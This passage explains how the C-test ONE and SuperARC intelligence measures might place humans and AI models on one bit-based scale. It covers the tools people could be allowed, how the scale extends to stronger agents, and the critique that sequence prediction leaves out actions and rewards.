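Nobody has placed humans on either scale. People took the original C-test, but Hernández-Orallo didn't test people on C-test ONE. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report no human scores on SuperARC and don't expect people to do particularly well on it. Zenil defines superintelligence as superhuman and flawless, so humans fall short of it by definition, but the definition doesn't measure the gap.

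C-test ONE could measure people on the same scale as AI models. Researchers would show people the same sequences, ask for the next five terms, and fit the same curve to the results. Suppose the median adult had an ability of 40 bits and the best mathematician in the sample had 120. The gap between them would be 80 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 160, would be 40 bits above the mathematician. These numbers are invented, but real ones would bear on the dispute about how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are. The sequences' difficulties come from a reference machine that is neither a person nor one of the agents being tested, so they would stay the same if more people or stronger models took the test.

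The researchers would have to decide whom to test and what help to allow. Many items need only patience and arithmetic once the rule is known, so paper or a spreadsheet could raise people's scores considerably. Looking up the periodic table would help too. Models had up to 16,000 tokens per reply, which has no obvious equivalent in human hours. Reporting separate scores for people with and without tools would be more informative than choosing one condition.

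Stronger agents built later could take the same items, so an agent at 250 bits would have a place on the existing scale. An agent that solved every item would again have no finite score. Testers would then need harder items and probably a more capable reference machine to carry out the longer rules. Hernández-Orallo expects to need a series of such machines, each covering part of the range.

Even a long and reliable version of this scale would measure only how well an agent finds a rule in evidence someone else has chosen. Legg and Hutter criticised the original C-test for this, and Legg and Veness don't consider the C-test a complete test of intelligence. The agent takes no actions, so it never has to decide what to try next, give up a reward now for a larger one later, or deal with other agents. A person might be poor at snooker-ball arithmetic but very good at all of these.

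Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as a next step, and would measure each one's difficulty by the smallest hint that lets the reference machine solve it. These games would restore the actions and rewards that sequences leave out.
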